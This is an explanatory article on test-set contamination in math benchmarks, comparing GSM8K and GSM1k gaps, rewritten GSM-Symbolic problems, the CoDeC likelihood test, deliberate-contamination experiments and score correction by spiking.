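Like Phi-3-mini-4k in the first version, Phi-2 could solve many new problems despite its gap. In the revised version, it solved 50.4% of GSM1k, close to the 54.4% solved by Llama-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 cannot have guessed these answers, because they are whole numbers and the problems are not multiple choice.

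A simple model shows how memory and ability can combine. Suppose that a model can solve a share a of new problems and has memorized the answers to a share m of the GSM8K test questions, regardless of difficulty. Memorized answers help only on questions that it would otherwise get wrong, so

gap = m(1 − a)

For Phi-2, this gives m = 0.063 / 0.496, or about 13%. Its ability alone would account for about 665 of its 747 correct answers on GSM8K, and memorization for the other 82. This is an upper estimate because it attributes the whole gap to memorization.

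Zhang and colleagues suggested that the strongest models had almost no gap either because they are good enough to solve the problems whether or not they have trained on them, or because their developers kept the data cleaner. A small gap is not enough to show which is right. By the same formula, a model that has memorized 20% of the answers will have a gap of 10 points if it can solve half of new problems, but only 1 point if it can solve 95%.

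Zhang and colleagues favoured greater ability as the explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and they thought it unlikely that the company had taken special care over the data for its largest model alone. The argument was reasonable in the paper's first version, where the other nine Mistral models had gaps of 1.9 to 9.9 points. In the revised version, the contrast it depends on has mostly disappeared, because those gaps range from 0.9 to 3.5 points and only Mistral Medium's is larger than chance would readily produce.

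The Llama 3 results support the idea better. In the revised version, the gap is 6.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model and 1.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The formula gives memorized shares of 20% and 14%, a small difference given the uncertainty in both gaps. The two models could have had similar exposure to GSM8K, and the larger one could have gained less from it because it already solved 90% of the new problems.

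Weaker models with small gaps are more informative about exposure. Llama-2-70B could solve only about half of GSM1k, so memorizing answers could have raised its GSM8K score substantially, yet its gap was 0.8 points. If the two sets are equally hard, it had memorized at most about 10% of the GSM8K answers, allowing for sampling error.

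## What later tests show about detecting contamination, 2024 to 2026

The GSM1k results did not show how much of each gap came from memorized test questions. Since then, researchers have rewritten GSM8K's questions, looked for new signs of memorization in the probabilities that models assign to text, and contaminated models on purpose to see the effect. Scale AI has also published GSM1k, which limits what the benchmark can show about newer models.

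### The release of GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues planned to keep GSM1k private temporarily and at first promised to release it by the end of 2025. They later moved the deadline up to June 2025, or sooner if three open models of different lineages reached 95% on GSM1k.

Scale AI used GSM1k for its public leaderboard, *Math*. People extracted each model's final answer by hand, and only 50 of the problems were public. When Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6%. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, at 95.6%, was the only open model above 95%, and three were needed to trigger the release of the full test.

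Scale AI put the GSM1k problems on Hugging Face in about March 2025. The dataset, *gsm1k*, gives each question and its whole-number answer but no worked solution. Anyone can now repeat the study or run checks that Zhang and colleagues did not report, such as measuring how well models predict GSM1k's text.

The cost is that developers may now collect GSM1k along with the rest of the web. If a model has memorized a share m′ of the GSM1k answers as well as a share m of the GSM8K ones, the earlier formula for the gap becomes

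gap = (m − m′)(1 − a)

A model that can solve half of new problems and has memorized 20% of the answers in both GSM8K and GSM1k would score 10 points too high on each, so the gap between its scores would be zero. A small gap is therefore no longer a sign of clean data for models whose training data postdates GSM1k's release. A large positive gap still counts against a model, because leaked GSM1k answers can only shrink it.

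Strong models were already scoring near the maximum on the test before its release. The largest gap that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have shown was 3.4 points, and the margin of error on its GSM1k score alone was about one point. When scores are this high, faulty questions matter as much as leaks. If 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 98%, while one that has memorized the official answers scores 100%. GSM8K-Platinum, a 2025 correction of the GSM8K test split, reduces this problem for GSM8K, but GSM1k would need the same treatment before a gap of one or two points meant much.

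### Old problems with new numbers

Changing the details of old problems takes less work than writing new ones. In October 2024, a team led by Apple researchers turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025). In one original question, Sophie's nephew has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls. The template keeps the story but draws the names and numbers at random, with limits that ensure the answer is a whole number. With 50 variants of each question, the set has 5,000 problems.

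The team tested 25 models. Results for six of them range from a drop of almost 8 points to a slight improvement:

| Model | Accuracy on the 100 originals | Average accuracy on the variants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 7.9 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k-instruct | 89.0 | 82.5 | 6.5 |
| Mathstral-7b-v0.1 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 0.1 |
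| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | −0.6 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues offered contamination as one explanation for the drops in accuracy. They also suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

The drops are less certain than they look, because each depends on only 100 original questions. At 87% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested each model separately and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Of the other four, three did worse on the variants and one did better. The 21 models may still have been affected, since a test with so few originals can easily miss a real drop of five points.

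Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the published template could not have produced the original question. The template draws the total number of toys from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, but in the original, Sophie's nephew has 62 toys and the answer is 14. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers. Using a separate test of addition, Ivanova's group estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges that fit the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, although it comes from a single template. The same change made a difference of only 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

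Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later reanalysed the whole set in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, measuring the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. Sophie's question scores log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1. A variant with three groups of 50 toys and a total of 300 would score about 7.6. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic were significantly larger than those in the original questions, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported.

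Długosz and colleagues then reran 20 of the open models and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁V + u_t

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u_t is the difficulty of template t. Because a question and its variants share the same u_t, the analysis in effect compares each question with its own variants. Eight of the 20 models had a significant b₁, before any correction for testing many models. For five of the eight, b₁ was not significant under any of the four alternative prompts the team tried, and controlling for the size of the numbers removed half of the remaining effects. Some models probably depend on the original wording or numbers, but GSM-Symbolic does not show that language models in general do.

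Mirzadeh and colleagues reported their largest drops in accuracy, of up to 65%, after adding an irrelevant remark to each question. A rerun in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with newly written remarks, because Apple had not released the originals. Accuracy again fell sharply, but many of the new remarks could reasonably change the answer, for instance by giving another price for the same item. On the 117 of 945 questions whose remarks were judged irrelevant in an audit, accuracy fell by at most about two points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The original drops are therefore poor evidence about either reasoning or contamination.

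A model can also do worse on newly written problems but not on rewritten ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a gap of 6.2 points on GSM1k in the revised version, yet did slightly better on GSM-Symbolic than on the originals. This could be chance, since its score on the 100 originals has a standard error of 4.4 points. But the two sets also measure different things, because a model that has learned from a leaked solution to add up the toys and subtract them from the total can use the same method when the numbers change. Changing the numbers therefore exposes memorized answers but may not expose memorized methods. Newly written problems can expose both if they are as hard as the originals.

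### Whether examples help

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoDeC, a test that needs no new problems. It measures how a model's predictions change when the model sees another example from the same dataset. An unfamiliar dataset becomes easier to predict because the example reveals its style and format. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall of the memorized text.

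For each text x, CoDeC calculates

Δ(x) = average log-likelihood of x after another example − average log-likelihood of x alone

The dataset's score is the percentage of texts for which Δ is negative. A question whose average log-likelihood rises from −1.20 to −1.05 has a Δ of +0.15 and does not count toward the score, while one that falls from −0.60 to −0.65 has a Δ of −0.05 and does. The published procedure averages Δ over five randomly chosen examples and ignores the first ten tokens of x, where the change of topic would distort the result.

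On models with known training data, CoDeC almost perfectly separated the datasets the models had trained on from those they had not. But the training sets were mostly general collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, newly digitized books and system logs, so the two groups differed in more than exposure. More convincingly, CoDeC's scores rose above 90% when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten datasets, including GSM8K.

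In the same experiments, after a model was trained on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, CoDeC also gave high scores for MMLU questions the model had never seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a type of text, and a high score on GSM8K does not show that a model trained on its particular questions. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They treat scores above 80% as a warning, scores from 60% to 80% as ambiguous, and lower scores as generally no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing the score with that of a model known to be clean.

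*Structural Chain-of-Thought* applied the CoDeC test to GSM8K. The scores were 21.2% for Gemma-2-2B, 28.2% for Qwen3-4B, 34.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 78.1% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. None reached the 80% threshold, but all were far above the 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates GSM8K, so the newer models are clearly more familiar with this kind of text. They have probably also trained on many more word problems of all kinds.

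The scores are also weak evidence about the test split. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* used 7,043 GSM8K problems, but the test split has only 1,319, so at least 5,724 of the problems (81%) must come from the training split, which developers may use freely.

The version with redefined operators, which scored 0% for every model, is a poor control because each altered problem included definitions of its new operators. An example with similar definitions makes the next problem's definitions much easier to predict, whether or not the model has memorized the accompanying word problem. Zawalski and colleagues had warned that added labels and other format changes lower CoDeC scores even for training data. This side effect would produce a score of zero, so the result cannot rule out other explanations for the original scores.

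*Structural Chain-of-Thought* reports another apparent sign of memorization in Qwen3-4B, which was trained to write out a calculation as a graph and then state an answer. The stated answer was correct under the new operator definitions only 0.2% of the time, but it matched the original GSM8K answer 42.0% of the time. The paper attributes this to memorized answers, but a model that ignored the new definitions and did ordinary arithmetic would give the same answers without memorizing them.

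Running CoDeC on GSM1k would be more informative, because the Gemma, Llama and Falcon models in the comparison all came out before Scale AI released GSM1k. If Falcon3's CoDeC score were 78% on GSM8K and close to zero on GSM1k, the model would have to be familiar with GSM8K in particular. Similar scores on both would suggest general practice with word problems.

### Known leaks

Researchers can check a detection method properly only when they know what a model trained on, and one way to know is to contaminate the model themselves. *Excess Separability* reproduces results for seven detection methods on models that had trained on certain benchmark questions once or twice. The probability that a method ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one was between 46.1% and 54.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own method, which looks for differences in a model's internal activity, did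 not detect the contamination either.

Leaks become easier to detect and start to affect scores as the number of copies grows. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed near that of models trained without the test set, but it jumped at around 100 copies. That many copies came to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training data, far more than an accidental leak would usually add.

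A single copy of the test set in the training data had little effect on accuracy but clearly lowered the loss on the test questions. Schaeffer and colleagues could see this because they had trained matching models without the copy and averaged over 5,000 questions. An outsider checking whether one finished model was trained on one question has neither advantage. The experiment also shows that a model can train on a whole test set without scoring higher on it.

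The gains that did appear depended on exact wording. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, even for models that had trained on 316 copies. In contrast, Yang and colleagues had found that Llama 2 gained almost as much from training on reworded GSM8K questions as from training on the originals. A 344-million-parameter model can recite a solution to a competition problem but has little ability to adapt it, which may explain the difference. A rewritten test set may therefore detect contamination well in weak models but miss it in stronger ones.

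*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* reports an experiment on GSM8K itself. The researchers trained a clean version of Llama-2-7B on general instructions and 660 problems from the training split. They then trained it further with 660 of the 1,319 test questions mixed in, going through them five times, and left out the other 659. Across 50 attempts at each question, the clean model was right 21.9% of the time and the contaminated one 54.3%.

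These figures can be used to check the simple formula for memorization. If a is 0.219 and contamination added 32.4 points, the formula gives a memorized share of m = 0.324 / 0.781, or about 42%, while the true leak was 50%. The estimate is too low partly because the contaminated model got worse at some questions. In real models, differences in difficulty and benchmark-like training also affect the gap, so the formula could be further off in either direction.

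The paper mainly evaluated techniques meant to stop a contaminated model from using memorized answers. One of them, LNE-blocking, brought the model's average accuracy to within 2.1 points of the clean version's, but only because two larger errors nearly cancelled. Memorized answers still added 10.4 points to the average, while the technique suppressed correct answers worth 8.4 points. Accuracy on individual questions differed from the clean version's by an average of 18.8 points.

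The gap between a model's GSM8K and GSM1k scores can mislead in the same way. If memorization adds three points to the GSM8K score and easier problems add three points to the GSM1k score, the gap is zero. The checks on GSM1k's difficulty were too weak to rule out a difference of that size.

### Correcting a score

If developers cooperate, they may be able to remove the effect of a leak from a score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, proposed that developers deliberately add a few test questions to the training data, in known numbers of copies, and keep others out. The known cases show how to convert a likelihood score into a probability P that the model has memorized a given question. A second model estimates the chance c that the first would have solved the question without a leak. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and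 0 for a wrong one, each question then contributes

P × c + (1 − P) × y

A correct answer with P = 0.9 and c = 0.4 counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1.

The team tested the correction on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their training data included benchmark questions. GSM8K was not among the benchmarks. In simulated tests where 30% of the MMLU questions had leaked in 64 or 256 copies, the correction reduced the typical error in the score from 13.1 points to 1.8. When the leaked questions had appeared only once, it raised the error from 1.8 points to 2.3. When the leaked questions were the hardest ones, it reduced the error only from 29.2 points to 15.4.

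Spiking is therefore most useful against heavy, verbatim leaks that are not concentrated in the hardest questions. The simulation did not include paraphrases. A private set like the original GSM1k was simpler for GSM8K, because a model's score on unseen problems needs no correction for leaks.

### What each test can establish

The choice of test depends on whether the aim is to measure ability, find a leak or estimate how many points the leak added. No single test does all three:

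| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New, private problems | How well a model solves problems it has not seen | Whether a gap comes from leaked questions, benchmark-like training or unequal difficulty |
| Old problems with new numbers | Whether correct answers depend on the original numbers | Whether the model learned the method from a leaked solution |
| Likelihood compared with matched new text | Whether a model is unusually familiar with the benchmark | How many points the familiarity added |
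| Search of the training data | Whether exact copies are present, and where | Whether there are paraphrases, and whether the copies affected the score |

*Excess Separability* recommends that creators of future benchmarks set aside a random part of the questions at the start and release it separately, which could avoid much of this uncertainty. The private and public questions would then differ in difficulty only by chance, and training on similar problems should help equally with both. An accuracy gap larger than chance would point to the publication of the questions as the cause. Small leaks would still be hard to detect, because with 660 questions in each half and accuracy near 75%, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.4 percentage points.
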